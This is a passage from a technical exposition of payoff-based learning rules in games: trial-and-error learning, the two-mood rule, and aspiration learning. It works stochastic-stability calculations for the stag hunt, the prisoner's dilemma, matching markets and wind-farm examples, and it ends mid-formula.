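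The rule does not favour good equilibria over bad ones. In the stag hunt, the easiest exit from either (A,A) or (B,B) has resistance 2, and two discontent hunters can settle at either equilibrium without further experiments. A mixed profile such as (A,B) leads to either equilibrium with one experiment. Both equilibria therefore have stochastic potential 4, and both are stable. How the hunters divide their time between them depends on how readily discontent players become content, and the theorem assumes almost nothing about that.

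### Making acceptance depend on the payoff

In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (2010; journal version 2012), Pradelski and Young use that freedom to choose among equilibria. They keep the four moods and change only how players accept what they find. A content player whose experiment raises its payoff by Δu no longer always adopts the new action, but does so with probability ε^G(Δu). A discontent player who earns u becomes content with probability ε^F(u), regardless of its old baseline, which they argue a player has largely forgotten after trying many options.

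The functions F and G are straight lines that slope downwards:

F(u) = f₀ − f₁u and G(Δu) = g₀ − g₁Δu,

where f₁ and g₁ are positive. Because ε is below 1, a smaller exponent means a larger probability, so players accept high payoffs and large gains more readily. For n players, the exponents must satisfy

0 < G(Δu) < 1/2 and 0 < F(u) < 1/(2n).

Accepting an improvement is therefore always more likely than making an experiment in the first place.

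Pradelski and Young illustrate the difference between careful and random search with a commuter. A content commuter occasionally tries another route and is more likely to adopt it if it saves a lot of time. If the usual route gets worse for several days, the commuter starts trying routes at random and eventually settles on one, and is more likely to settle on a route if it is fast. Under the original rule, the commuter could settle as readily on a slow route as on a fast one.

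### The stag hunt by resistances

Pradelski and Young work through the stag hunt used here, with the labels swapped and all payoffs multiplied by 100. Rescaled to the payoffs used here, their functions are F(u) = 0.1 − 0.1u and G(Δu) = 0.5 − Δu. The calculation must include the four profiles at which both hunters are content and a state D in which both are discontent. D is now its own recurrence class because the probability of leaving it goes to zero, though slowly, as ε goes to zero.

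Leaving (A,A) takes two experiments. When the row player tries B twice in a row, the column player's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for two periods, which makes the column player discontent. If the column player's random search then picks B twice in a row, the row player becomes discontent too. The same happens at (B,B) when the row player tries A twice, since the column player's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

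At (A,B), the hunter who plays A earns 0.1 and could earn 0.4 by switching to B. To switch, it must experiment once and accept the gain of 0.3, and these two steps have a combined resistance of 1 + G(0.3) = 1.2. The other hunter could raise its payoff from 0.3 to 0.5 by switching to A, and that switch has resistance 1 + G(0.2) = 1.3.

To enter a profile from D, both hunters must draw their actions in it and accept the payoffs they get. The draws add no resistance, so the resistance of entering a profile is the sum of the two hunters' exponents F. This is 2 × F(0.5) = 0.10 for (A,A), 2 × F(0.4) = 0.12 for (B,B), and F(0.1) + F(0.3) = 0.16 for a mixed profile.

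| From | To | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | D | 2 |
| (B,B) | D | 2 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | (B,B) | 1.2 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | (A,A) | 1.3 |
| D | (A,A) | 0.10 |
| D | (B,B) | 0.12 |
| D | (A,B) or (B,A) | 0.16 |

In the best tree rooted at (A,A), both mixed profiles lead to (B,B), (B,B) leads to D, and D leads to (A,A). Its resistance is 1.2 + 1.2 + 2 + 0.10 = 4.50. In the best tree rooted at (B,B), both mixed profiles lead to (B,B), (A,A) leads to D, and D leads to (B,B). Its resistance is 1.2 + 1.2 + 2 + 0.12 = 4.52. A tree rooted at a mixed profile has resistance of at least 5.36, and one rooted at D has resistance 6.40. Only (A,A), the payoff-dominant equilibrium, is therefore stochastically stable.

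The mixed profiles lead more easily to hares than to the stag, as risk dominance would suggest, but this doesn't affect the outcome. Both trees use the same two arrows of 1.2, because hunters who fall back on hares can still reach the stag through D. The equilibria are equally hard to leave, so the one that is easier to enter from D is selected.

The difference of 0.02 is tiny. At ε = 0.01, a discontent hunter accepts a payoff of 0.5 with probability 79 per cent and a payoff of 0.4 with probability 76 per cent. Ignoring constant factors, the hunters spend ε^(−0.02), or only about 1.1, times as long at (A,A) as at (B,B). For the ratio to reach nine to one, ε would have to fall to around 10⁻⁴⁸. A steeper F helps, but even with the steepest straight line that the bounds allow in this game, ε would have to be about one in 40 million. Pradelski and Young leave open whether the rule favours the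 right states at larger values of ε in some classes of games. The exponents in their own example give little reason to expect it there.

### The theorem, with and without an equilibrium

The sum of payoffs enters the result through the moment when everybody is discontent. All n players must accept their payoffs at a profile a, and their acceptance probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up:

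F(U₁(a)) + … + F(Uₙ(a)) = n f₀ − f₁W(a).

A profile with a larger total W is therefore easier to enter. The players need not know or care about W. Each responds only to its own payoff, and the product of their separate probabilities depends on W.

The bounds on F and G ensure that an equilibrium has a smaller stochastic potential than any other profile, however large the other profile's total is. Leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2. Leaving any other profile takes one experiment and one acceptance, which together have resistance below 1.5 because G is below 1/2. The exit resistances therefore differ by more than 0.5. Entering any profile from D has resistance between 0 and 0.5, since each of the n exponents is below 1/(2n), so a higher total can't make up for the difference in exit resistance. All equilibria have the same exit resistance, so among them the one with the largest total has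 the smallest stochastic potential.

In interdependent games with at least one pure equilibrium, the stochastically stable states are exactly the efficient Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule still leads to mutual defection, the only equilibrium. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, trace this focus on equilibria to the hopeful and watchful moods, which the rule that maximizes total welfare lacks.

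If a game has no pure equilibrium, the original theorem has nothing to offer, but the efficient version still gives a definite prediction. Let S(a) be the largest gain that any player could make by changing its action alone at profile a. The stable profiles are those that maximize

f₁W(a) − g₁S(a).

A high total makes a profile easier to enter, and a tempting deviation makes it easier to leave. Pradelski and Young give this example, again with payoffs divided by 100:

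| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.30, 0.30 | 0, 0.40 |
| **B** | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.10, 0.20 |

Best replies form a cycle. (A,A) has the largest total, 0.60, but the column player can gain 0.10 by leaving it. At (B,A), the total is 0.47 and the largest gain from deviating is 0.06. At (B,B), the total is 0.30, but nobody can gain more than 0.03. The outcome depends on the ratio g₁/f₁, which sets how much stability counts relative to welfare. A ratio below 3.25 selects (A,A), a ratio between 3.25 and about 5.7 selects (B,A), and a higher ratio selects (B,B). An engineer who cares about total output should therefore make acceptance respond strongly to the level of payoffs and only weakly to the gains from experiments.

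Adding payoffs this way makes their scale matter. If one player's payoffs are doubled, that player counts twice as much in the total, and its temptations count twice as much in S. Players may also have different functions F and G within the same bounds, and the functions need not be straight lines. The rule then selects an equilibrium where switching to any other equilibrium can't make one player better off without making another worse off, but it may not have the largest sum of payoffs. Players can experiment at different rates without changing the result in the limit, as long as those rates shrink in proportion.

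The efficient version needs interdependence even when a game has an obvious equilibrium. The previous section's three-hunter game is not interdependent, because a hunter who goes after hares earns 0.4 whatever the others do. When all three hunt hares, no hunter can make another discontent, so leaving still takes three simultaneous experiments. But when all three hunt the stag, one hunter who tries hares twice in a row is enough to make the other two discontent. The rule therefore leaves them with hares. If each hunter's catch depended even slightly on what the others did, the game would be interdependent and the rule would select the stag, as the theorem states, because with exact payoffs even the smallest change is enough to alter a mood.

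### People inside a black box

Young did not intend his rule to describe people, and Pradelski and Young do not claim that theirs does. But people sometimes have to act without knowing what game they are in. In *Learning in a black box*, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) tested whether people then search as these rules assume.

The experiment used a voluntary contribution game. In each period, every member of a group of four received 40 coins and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the total contribution by 1.6 or 6.4 and divided the result equally among the four. With the low multiplier, a contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to its owner, so each person earns most by keeping everything, but if everyone contributed everything, each would earn 64 coins instead of 40. With the high multiplier, a contributed coin returns 1.6 coins, so contributing everything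 is best for both the individual and the group.

In the black-box condition, the 236 participants didn't know any of this. Their instructions described a box that took in their coins and returned an amount set by a mathematical function with a random component. They saw only their own contributions and payoffs. They played 20 periods with each multiplier, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every period. They also played another 40 periods under different information. The main analysis uses 4,960 decisions from the eight sessions in which the black box came first.

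People searched more after bad results. They repeated their previous contribution 33 per cent of the time when their payoff had held steady or risen, and 23 per cent of the time when it had fallen. When they changed it, they moved by an average of 11.4 coins after a fall and 9.2 coins otherwise, and the changes also varied more after a fall. After trying a new contribution, they went back to the old one 21 per cent of the time if the payoff fell and 8 per cent of the time if it did not. All these differences were significant at the 1 per cent level.

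One comparison by Nax and colleagues comes close to Young's passive error. It covered people who had kept the same contribution for two periods and whose payoff had changed only because of what others did. These people were 13 per cent (±4 points) more likely to change their contribution in the next period after a drop in payoff than after a rise. They could not have known that others had caused the change.

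These results support the direction of the responses that Young's rule predicts, but not the rule as a whole. A content player under the rule almost always repeats its action, while the participants changed theirs two-thirds of the time even after good results. A player under the rule also returns to its baseline whenever an experiment fails, but only about a fifth of the participants' failed trials ended that way. Part of the difference may arise because payoffs moved constantly as other people changed their contributions, so participants could seldom tell whether their own change had caused a rise or fall. Nax and colleagues tested separate patterns of search and did not try to fit the moods to the data.

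The patterns were broadly the same when participants knew the rules of the game and saw what others contributed, so they may reflect a general habit rather than a response to lacking this information. The habit didn't reliably lead people to equilibrium within 20 periods. With the low multiplier, contributions drifted down towards zero, as equilibrium requires. With the high multiplier, only some people learned to contribute everything.

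### Finding partners without knowing one's preferences

Trial-and-error learning has a recent theoretical application in matching markets, where members of two groups look for partners. On the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, employers offer short contracts to workers, and neither side knows how good the other is until they have worked together. A matching is stable if no employer and worker would both prefer each other to their current partners. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that every such market has at least one stable matching, but their method for finding one requires everyone's rankings of potential partners.

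There can be several stable matchings, and the two sides may disagree about which is best. Suppose employer X prefers worker 1 and employer Y prefers worker 2, while worker 1 prefers Y and worker 2 prefers X. The matching that gives each employer its favourite is stable because no employer wants to change, and the one that gives each worker their favourite is stable because no worker does.

In one version of the problem, only the employers learn, and workers always accept the best offer they receive. The equilibria of the employers' game are then exactly the stable matchings, and the one that every employer likes best also gives the employers the largest total payoff. A rule that selects an efficient equilibrium would therefore find that matching, but the game is not interdependent, because no rival can take away a worker who is already with the employer they rank first. Shah, Ferguson and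 Marden (2024), in *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences*, therefore designed a rule with three moods, leaving out hopeful. It keeps the payoff-dependent acceptance probabilities, and an employer that loses its worker makes only occasional offers.

For small enough ε, this rule leads to the employers' best stable matching with probability as close to one as desired. In a simulation with three employers, three workers, 1,000 starting points and ε = 0.001, the share of runs at any stable matching levelled off within the first 10,000 periods. The share at the employers' best stable matching kept rising after that, which suggests that selecting among stable matchings takes longer than finding one.

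Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024), in *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, then dropped the assumption that workers know their preferences. A worker must provisionally accept a new employer to learn what the job is worth, and may then return to the old one, so an employer cannot conclude from one accepted offer that it can keep the worker. When an experiment succeeds, the employer therefore becomes hopeful, stores the offer as a trial, and repeats it in the next period before adopting it. Under Young's rule, hopeful players wait to see whether another player's change will last, and here they also check whether their own will.

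This rule leads to a stable matching, though not to any particular one. The proof again relies on counting experiments. In an unstable matching, some employer and worker prefer each other to their current partners, and a single offer brings them together. Alvin Roth and John Vande Vate showed in 1990 that a series of such offers can turn any unstable matching into a stable one. Leaving a stable matching has a resistance of at least 2, because after a single new offer at least one of the two prefers their old partner.

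Workers who know that the employers follow this rule can exploit it. In the modified version, a worker who receives a better offer pursues it only with probability ε^G(u), which is higher for better employers. An unemployed worker responds with probability ε^F(u), where F lies between 0.5 and 1 and G lies between 0 and 0.5. If all workers use the modified version while the employers keep to the original rule, play concentrates on the stable matching that is best for every worker. In the example, employers X and Y each end up with the worker they like less. Shah and colleagues do not claim that these rules have practical use.

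## The two-mood rule: maximizing total welfare

Under the efficient version of trial-and-error learning, two players in the prisoner's dilemma still end up defecting, because the rule selects the highest total payoff only among equilibria. Marden and colleagues circulated a simpler rule in 2011, and published it in 2014, that selects the highest total payoff across all profiles. It keeps the content and discontent moods and drops the hopeful and watchful ones, so players no longer wait a period before reacting to a change. Papers usually call this rule mood-based, though Chasparis called it mode-based in 2018 and Taupin and colleagues call it Optimal Distributed Learning.

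### The rule

Each player stores a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood. Payoffs are at least 0 and less than 1. The designer chooses ε and a constant c that is at least n, the number of players. Every period then goes as follows.

1. A content player repeats its baseline action with probability 1 − ε^c. With probability ε^c it experiments with one of its other actions, chosen at random.
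2. A discontent player draws at random from all its actions.
3. If a content player's action and payoff both match its baselines, nothing changes for that player.
4. Every other player stores the action it has just played and the payoff u it has just received as its new baselines. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), and discontent otherwise.

The last step applies to a discontent player, a content player that has experimented, and a content player whose payoff has changed because of another player. None of them can go back to an old baseline. Under the four-mood rules, a player whose experiment fails returns to its usual action in the next period, but under the two-mood rule it has already overwritten that action.

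Taupin and colleagues point out that, oddly, a player can become discontent after its payoff rises. If ε = 0.01 and a content player experiments and its payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.8, it becomes content with the new action with probability 40 per cent and discontent with probability 60 per cent. As ε shrinks, almost any change, for better or worse, leads to discontent.

Players are also much choosier than under the efficient four-mood rule. At ε = 0.01, a discontent hunter in the stag hunt accepts payoffs of 0.5 and 0.4 with probabilities of 10 and 6 per cent, compared with 79 and 76 per cent under that rule. Both probabilities are lower, but the ratio between them is larger, and this ratio determines how strongly the rule favours good profiles over mediocre ones.

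### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers interdependent games in which every player follows the rule. A state is stochastically stable exactly when its baseline profile has the largest possible sum of payoffs, every baseline payoff equals what the player earns at that profile, and everyone is content. The profile need not be an equilibrium, and the game need not have one. In matching pennies, for example, all four profiles have the same total payoff, so all four are stable. The theorem also requires a given profile to produce the same payoffs every time, so researchers who use the rule in bandit problems, where payoffs are noisy, have had to adapt it. Shah and Marden show that if one player departs from the rule, that player can lead the others to a different outcome.

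The recurrence classes are those of the process with ε set to zero. In that process, content players never experiment, and a player whose payoff changes becomes discontent and stays that way. If at least one player is discontent, interdependence guarantees that the discontent players' random choices will eventually change the payoff of a content player, who then becomes discontent too. This continues until everyone is discontent. The recurrence classes are therefore one settled state for each action profile, in which everyone is content and has the correct baseline payoff, and a single class D, in which everyone is discontent.

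Moving from a settled state to D has resistance c, the resistance of a single experiment. The experimenter almost always becomes discontent, and the discontent then spreads without adding resistance. This holds at every profile, so an equilibrium is no harder to leave than any other profile. Under the four-mood rules, leaving an equilibrium took two experiments.

Entering the settled state of profile a from D requires every player to draw its part of a, which has no resistance, and to accept the payoff it gets there. As under the efficient four-mood rule, the acceptance probabilities multiply:

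ε^(1−U₁(a)) × … × ε^(1−Uₙ(a)) = ε^(n−W(a)).

The resistance is therefore n − W(a), which is smallest where the total payoff is largest.

Now let K be the number of action profiles. One tree rooted at a has an arrow from each of the other K − 1 settled states to D and an arrow from D to a. Its total resistance is

c(K − 1) + n − W(a).

No tree rooted at a can have a lower total resistance. Each of the other K − 1 settled states needs an outgoing arrow, and each of those arrows contains at least one experiment. The tree must also contain a path from D to a, along which each player i has to accept the payoff U_i(a), which adds 1 − U_i(a) to the resistance. Experiments and acceptances are different events, so their resistances add up to at least the total above. The first term is the same for every profile, so the profile with the largest W has the smallest stochastic potential.

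We still have to rule out D. A tree rooted there needs an exit from each of the K settled states, so its resistance is cK. That exceeds the resistance of the best profile's tree by c − n + W(a), which is positive because c is at least n and the best total is above zero. If players experimented so often that c fell below n minus the best total, they would spend most of their time discontent and searching. Setting c to n avoids this without requiring anyone to know the payoffs.

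### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, both hunters go for the stag at (A,A) and for hares at (B,B). The game has two players and four profiles, so every tree rooted at a profile has resistance 3c + 2 − W.

| Root of the tree | Total payoff W | Resistance from D | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3c + 1.0 |
| (B,B) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3c + 1.2 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3c + 1.6 |
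| All-discontent, D | – | – | 4c |

With c = 2 these come to 7.0, 7.2, 7.6 and 8, so only (A,A) is stable. Risk dominance does not affect the result. It measures how much a hunter loses by deviating alone, but under this rule a hunter who deviates from either equilibrium almost always leaves both hunters discontent, whatever the size of the loss.

Suppose both hunters are content at (A,A), with ε = 0.01, and the row player tries B. The row player earns 0.3 and becomes discontent with 96 per cent probability. The column player's payoff drops to 0.1, and it becomes discontent with 98 per cent probability. A single experiment is therefore likely to end the hunt, but this lowers average payoffs only slightly because experiments are rare. Each hunter experiments about once every 10,000 periods, so a settled profile lasts about 5,000 periods on average, while the search that follows takes only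 about 110.

Solving the Markov chain for these values shows that the hunters spend about 61 per cent of their time at (A,A), 27 per cent at (B,B), 9 per cent at the mismatched profiles and 2 per cent searching. The gap in potential is 0.2, ten times the gap in the corresponding example for the efficient four-mood rule, but still modest. To spend 90 per cent of their time at (A,A), the hunters would need an ε of about 1 in 66,000, and each would then experiment about once in 4.4 billion periods.

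### The prisoner's dilemma

This rule behaves differently from all the earlier ones in the prisoner's dilemma. The total payoff is 1.0 for mutual cooperation, (A,A), 0.8 for each lopsided profile and 0.4 for mutual defection, (B,B), so the stochastic potentials are 3c + 1.0, 3c + 1.2 and 3c + 1.6, respectively. Mutual cooperation has the lowest potential, so it is the only stable outcome, while mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, has the highest.

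Either player could gain 0.3 by defecting. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the row player experiments with B, earning 0.8. It becomes content with B with probability 40 per cent. The column player now earns nothing, which it accepts with probability 1 per cent. Otherwise it starts choosing at random. As soon as it picks B, the row player's payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the row player almost certainly becomes discontent too. The row player therefore can't keep its gain unless the column player accepts a payoff of zero. Moving from (A,A) to (B,B) has resistance c + 1.6, and moving back has resistance c + 1.0.

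The column player's reaction looks like the punishment in folk theorems, which show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors. Marden and colleagues note that these results depend on players responding to what they have seen others do. Here the column player knows only that its payoff has changed, not that anyone defected.

Marden and colleagues analyzed a slightly different prisoner's dilemma by hand, in which a lone defector earns 2/3 and mutual defection gives each player 1/3. The payoffs total 2/3 in every profile except mutual cooperation. With c = 2, the potential is 7 for mutual cooperation, 7⅓ for each of the other three profiles, and 8 for D.

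The rule favours the highest total payoff, which does not always come from cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation pays only 0.45 each and a lone defector earns 0.95, with the other payoffs as before. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs now total 0.95 when one player defects and 0.90 when both cooperate, so the players will spend nearly all their time with one exploiting the other. By symmetry they take turns in the long run and average 0.475 each, slightly more than they would get from cooperating, but any one spell of exploitation can last a very long time. The designer has to decide whether the sum of payoffs is worth maximizing, as it obviously is for a wind farm's output.

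### A version that keeps what works

Taupin and colleagues fixed the rule's odder behaviors while keeping its guarantee. In their version, a content player whose experiment does not raise its payoff returns to its old baselines and stays content. If the experiment does raise its payoff, the player adopts the new action with some probability and otherwise returns to its old baselines. A player that repeats its baseline action and earns more than before raises its baseline payoff. It becomes discontent only if it repeats its baseline action and earns less.

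The rule still does not favor equilibria, because one experiment can disrupt any profile through its effect on the other players. At mutual defection, for example, if one player tries cooperating once, the other is left with a baseline payoff of 0.8 that it cannot keep earning. The hopeful mood avoids this problem.

Players in this version experiment with probability ε. When discontent, they accept a payoff u with probability ε^F(u), where F(u) must be below 1/n. The original rule has almost the same form. Its experiment probability is η = ε^c and its acceptance probability is η^((1−u)/c), but the exponent (1−u)/c is at most 1/n rather than strictly below it. If F decreases linearly in u, the stable profiles are again those with the largest total payoff.

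The new version also allows payoffs of exactly 1, and a player who earns 1 stops experimenting because it cannot do better. If some profile gives every player 1, the players are certain to reach such a profile eventually and never leave it. This guarantee is much stronger than stochastic stability, which only limits how often they leave. However, the guarantee requires that the designer know the highest possible payoff in advance and that the game have a profile in which every player earns it.

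### When one player cannot be disturbed

The proof relied on discontent spreading to everyone. It cannot do so in the two-player game introduced earlier, because the column player has no effect on the row player's payoff:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| **B** | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Marden and colleagues use resistances to show why the rule settles on (A,A) and not on (B,B), which has the larger total. Besides the four settled states and D, there are now two more recurrence classes, in which the row player is content with A or with B while the column player searches. In an interdependent game such a state could not last, because the column player's random choices would soon disturb the row player. With c = 2, the resistances that decide the outcome are these:

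| From | To | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Any settled profile | A state with at least one player discontent | 2 |
| D | Row player content with A | 0.5 |
| D | Row player content with B | 0.75 |
| Row player content with A, column player discontent | (A,A) | 0.75 |
| Row player content with B, column player discontent | (B,B) | 0.25 |

The best tree rooted at (A,A) uses the lowest-resistance exit from every other state. Its total resistance is 7.5, made up of 6 for the three other settled profiles plus 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.25. A tree rooted at (B,B) cannot use all the lowest-resistance exits, because they would form a loop from D to (A,A) and back to D. Having the row player accept B at 0.75 instead of A at 0.5 breaks the loop with the least added resistance, which brings the total to 7.75.

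If both players had to accept a profile together, (B,B) would win, with a resistance of 1.0 from D against 1.25 for (A,A). But the row player can settle first, without the column player, and it settles more readily on A, which gives it a higher payoff. The column player must then choose its best response to A, and its searching cannot make the row player reconsider. The column player's payoff of 0.75 at (B,B) therefore doesn't affect the row player's choice.

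Marden and colleagues describe their result as applying to games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without coincidental ties, and such games are always interdependent. But the ties in this game can have a physical cause. If the row player is a turbine at the front of a wind farm and the column player is the turbine behind it, the front turbine's output is the same whatever the rear one does, because the rear turbine does not affect the wind that reaches the front. Menon and Baras (2013) observe in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization* that interdependence need not hold in a wind farm, the case that motivated the rule.

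### Restoring the link with one bit

An earlier proposal for wind farms had the turbines communicate to compute substitute payoffs that would make the game interdependent. Menon and Baras's method needs much less communication. After each period, every player broadcasts its mood, a single bit, to the players in range. A content player that hears from a discontent one almost always becomes discontent itself, so discontent can spread through messages where it cannot spread through payoffs.

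The condition can be stated exactly by drawing an arrow from one player to another whenever the first can change the second's payoff or the second can hear the first's messages. At every action profile, it must be possible to get from any player to any other by following arrows. In a single row of turbines where each disturbs the next one downwind, the arrows already run from front to back, so adding one message link from the last turbine to the first satisfies the condition. The designer needs to know roughly which turbines affect which, but still doesn't need a formula for the power.

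Menon and Baras also let ε shrink over time. If the experiment probabilities ε^c in successive periods add up to infinity, the probability that the players choose a welfare-maximizing profile tends to one. An experiment probability of 1/t in period t just meets this condition, and a player who stayed content throughout would then experiment about 14 times in the first million periods. Their version also allows for players that can change their actions only gradually, such as a robot that can move only to a neighbouring position, as long as each player can eventually reach any of its actions from any other.

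Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, extend the one-bit idea and drop moods and baselines. All players choose actions at random for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a player whose payoff u exceeds its own minimum standard broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise it broadcasts a 0. For each of its actions, a player counts the rounds in which it played that action and everyone broadcast a 1. After the last round, it commits to the action with the highest count.

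The probability that everyone broadcasts a 1 at an acceptable profile a is ε^(n−W(a)), the same product that determines how easily players enter a profile under the two-mood rule. In the two-turbine game with ε = 0.01 and minimum standards of zero, the players approve (B,B) 1 per cent of the time it comes up and (A,A) 0.3 per cent of the time. They never approve the other two profiles, where the column player earns nothing. The row player therefore counts about three approvals of B for every approval of A. Because these counts depend on the column player's broadcasts, they reflect the column player's payoff as well, and the row player commits to B even though A gives it twice the payoff.

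This method works in any finite game with a single best profile, provided that ε is small enough. The bound on the welfare lost along the way grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the constant in front of that logarithm is enormous. For ten players with two actions each, if all 1,024 profiles are acceptable, the theorem prescribes more than a trillion rounds of random play before anyone commits.

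The two-mood rule has no comparable bound. The 2011 paper contains worked examples but no simulations. Kiremitci and colleagues simulated the rule in a game with ten players who each had two actions, trying values of ε between 0.00001 and 0.5. Even with the best of these values, the players spent a negligible share of ten billion steps at the welfare-maximizing profile, and their total payoff averaged about 11 per cent below the maximum.

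## Aspiration learning: a standard that follows average experience

Under the two-mood rule, a player overwrites its baselines after a single unexpected payoff. In aspiration learning, each player's standard changes much more slowly because it is a running average of the player's past payoffs, called the aspiration level. Karandikar and colleagues proved in 1998 that two players who learn this way cooperate most of the time. Chasparis and colleagues extended the rule to any number of players and actions, and proved that it leads to the desirable profiles in many coordination games.

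### The rule

A player remembers only its last action and its aspiration level ρ. Each period has three steps.

1. The player plays its current action and receives a payoff u.
2. If u is at least ρ, the player is satisfied and will repeat the action. If u falls short by d = ρ − u, it repeats the action with probability 1 − kd, or with a small fixed probability h if that is larger. Otherwise it switches to one of its other actions at random.
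3. The aspiration level moves to ρ + s(u − ρ) + r. The last term is usually zero, but with probability λ it is a tremble, a random number between −ζ and ζ.

The constant k sets how strongly a shortfall drives the player to switch, and the switching probability never exceeds 1 − h. The rule also keeps ρ within fixed limits just outside the range of possible payoffs.

Suppose a stag hunter aspires to 0.5 and earns 0.1, with k = 0.2 and s = 0.001. It switches with a probability of 8 per cent, and its aspiration level falls only to 0.4996. If its payoff stayed at 0.1, the gap between aspiration and payoff would take about 700 periods to halve.

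Under simple experimentation, by contrast, the same hunter would lower its stored baseline payoff from 0.5 to 0.1 at once. The four-mood rules needed their hopeful and watchful moods to keep one odd period from having such an effect. With an aspiration level, the small step size prevents it. But the player has no baseline action to return to, so if it switches to a worse action, it can get back only by switching again.

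Players don't experiment deliberately either. A tremble changes a player's aspiration level, and the player changes its action only if the new level is higher than its payoff. Only upward trembles can therefore start a search. If a settled player's aspiration level trembles downwards, the player stays satisfied while the level climbs back.

### From infinitely many states to finitely many

Aspiration levels can take any value in an interval, so the process has infinitely many states. The resistance trees used so far need a finite number. Chasparis and colleagues avoid this problem by analyzing what happens between trembles.

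Without trembles, play always settles on one action profile. While everyone repeats the same actions, each player's shortfall and probability of switching are multiplied by 1 − s every period. For a player who starts with a modest shortfall d, the switching probabilities add up to kd/s, so the chance of never switching again is roughly e^(−kd/s). That chance is positive for every player, whatever the profile. If somebody does switch, the same reasoning applies to the new profile, so the players eventually stop switching for good. Their aspiration levels then converge to the payoffs they are receiving. There is one such settled state for each action profile, just as under the two-mood rule.

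When trembles are very rare, the players almost always have time to settle before the next one, and two players hardly ever tremble at once. The process therefore behaves like a finite chain that jumps between settled states. In each jump, exactly one player trembles, and the rule then runs without trembles until play settles again. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* proves that, in every finite game, the long-run distribution of the full process converges to that of this chain as λ goes to zero.

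Every profile keeps a positive share of the time even as trembles vanish. A single upward tremble can lead a player to any of its actions, and there is some chance that everyone then stays put, so the chain can move between any two profiles by changing one player's action at a time. Rare experiments were enough to separate good profiles from bad ones under the baseline and mood rules, but aspiration learning needs a second limit, in which the step size s also goes to zero.

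The 1998 paper derived a similar reduction for two players, but its proof contained an error. It assumed that when exactly one player trembles, the process has the *strong Feller property*, which means that the probability of landing in any given set of states varies continuously with the starting state. The process lacks this property because the new aspiration level of the player who doesn't tremble follows exactly from the old one. The probability that this level equals a particular number can be 1 from one starting point and 0 from another arbitrarily close by. The corrected proof by Chasparis and colleagues needs only the ordinary Feller property, which the process does have. This property requires only that the averages of continuous functions vary continuously with the starting state.

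### The efficiency theorem

The second result covers the coordination games defined in the first section. These games meet three conditions. First, every player's payoff at a desirable profile is at least as high as at any profile that is not desirable. Second, players have better replies that hurt nobody else. Third, dissatisfaction can spread from player to player at a bad equilibrium. The game is *strict* if every player's payoff is strictly higher at every desirable profile than at any profile that is not desirable. Some games allow more than one choice of the desirable set. In the stag hunt, the set could be (A,A) alone or both (A,A) and (B,B), but choosing the larger set would make any guarantee much less useful.

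The theorem applies to strict coordination games that satisfy at least one of two hypotheses. Let Δ_min be the least that any player can lose when play moves from a desirable profile to one that is not desirable.

- **H1:** At every profile, the payoffs of any two players differ by less than Δ_min.
- **H2:** The desirable profiles are exactly those at which every player earns its highest possible payoff.

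If trembles are small enough, the share of time that the finite chain spends outside the desirable set goes to zero as s goes to zero. The order of the limits matters because, for each step size, trembles must first become rare enough for play to settle between them.

The proof compares how easily a single tremble moves play into the desirable set and out of it. At a bad equilibrium, the first player in the order trembles upwards and switches. By the third condition, the next player then becomes dissatisfied, followed by the one after that, until everyone is searching. They can then jump to a desirable profile, which pays all of them more than they aspire to, and stay there. This sequence takes only a few periods, so its probability doesn't shrink with s.

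Leaving the desirable set takes far longer. After a tremble at a desirable profile, the players may well start searching, but their aspirations are still close to what they used to earn. Before they can settle at a bad profile, their aspirations must fall, which takes a number of periods proportional to 1/s. The probability that they fail to settle at a desirable profile for that long decreases exponentially in 1/s. In the long run, moves into the desirable set must be as frequent as moves out of it, so if moves out become vanishingly rare while a bad equilibrium remains easy to leave, play can spend hardly any time at the bad equilibrium. The second condition rules out the remaining profiles, because better replies that hurt nobody lead away from them with a probability that also doesn't shrink with s.

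The hypotheses matter because one player could otherwise stay demanding after its tremble while the others settle for less. H1 prevents this by keeping the players' payoffs, and so their aspirations, close together. Under H2, there may be several desirable profiles, but each player's payoff is the same at all of them, so a player whose aspiration has returned to that level will accept any of them.

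The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma. The row player likes (B,A) best and the column player likes it least, so only the set of all four profiles meets the first condition, which makes the theorem trivial. The 1998 result for two players does cover this game, so the extension to many players omits the case that made the rule interesting. The theorem also does not cover the three-hunter game, in which hunting hares always yields 0.4. When all three hunt hares, one hunter's switch to the stag does not lower the others' payoffs, so they never become dissatisfied.

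Chasparis and colleagues mention a related rule by Arieli and Babichenko that applies beyond coordination games but only to two players. Each player commits to a series of actions for a block of fixed length, then compares its payoff from that block with its average payoff over all earlier blocks. If the blocks are long enough, the two players' payoffs end up close to Pareto-efficient.

### The stag hunt

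If (A,A) is the only desirable profile in the stag hunt, leaving it lowers a hunter's payoff by at least 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, so Δ_min is 0.1. At (A,B), one hunter earns 0.1 and the other 0.3, a difference of 0.2, so H1 fails. H2 holds because both hunters earn their highest payoff, 0.5, only at (A,A).

Under H2, the proof requires

ζ < Δ_min² / (4 Δ_max),

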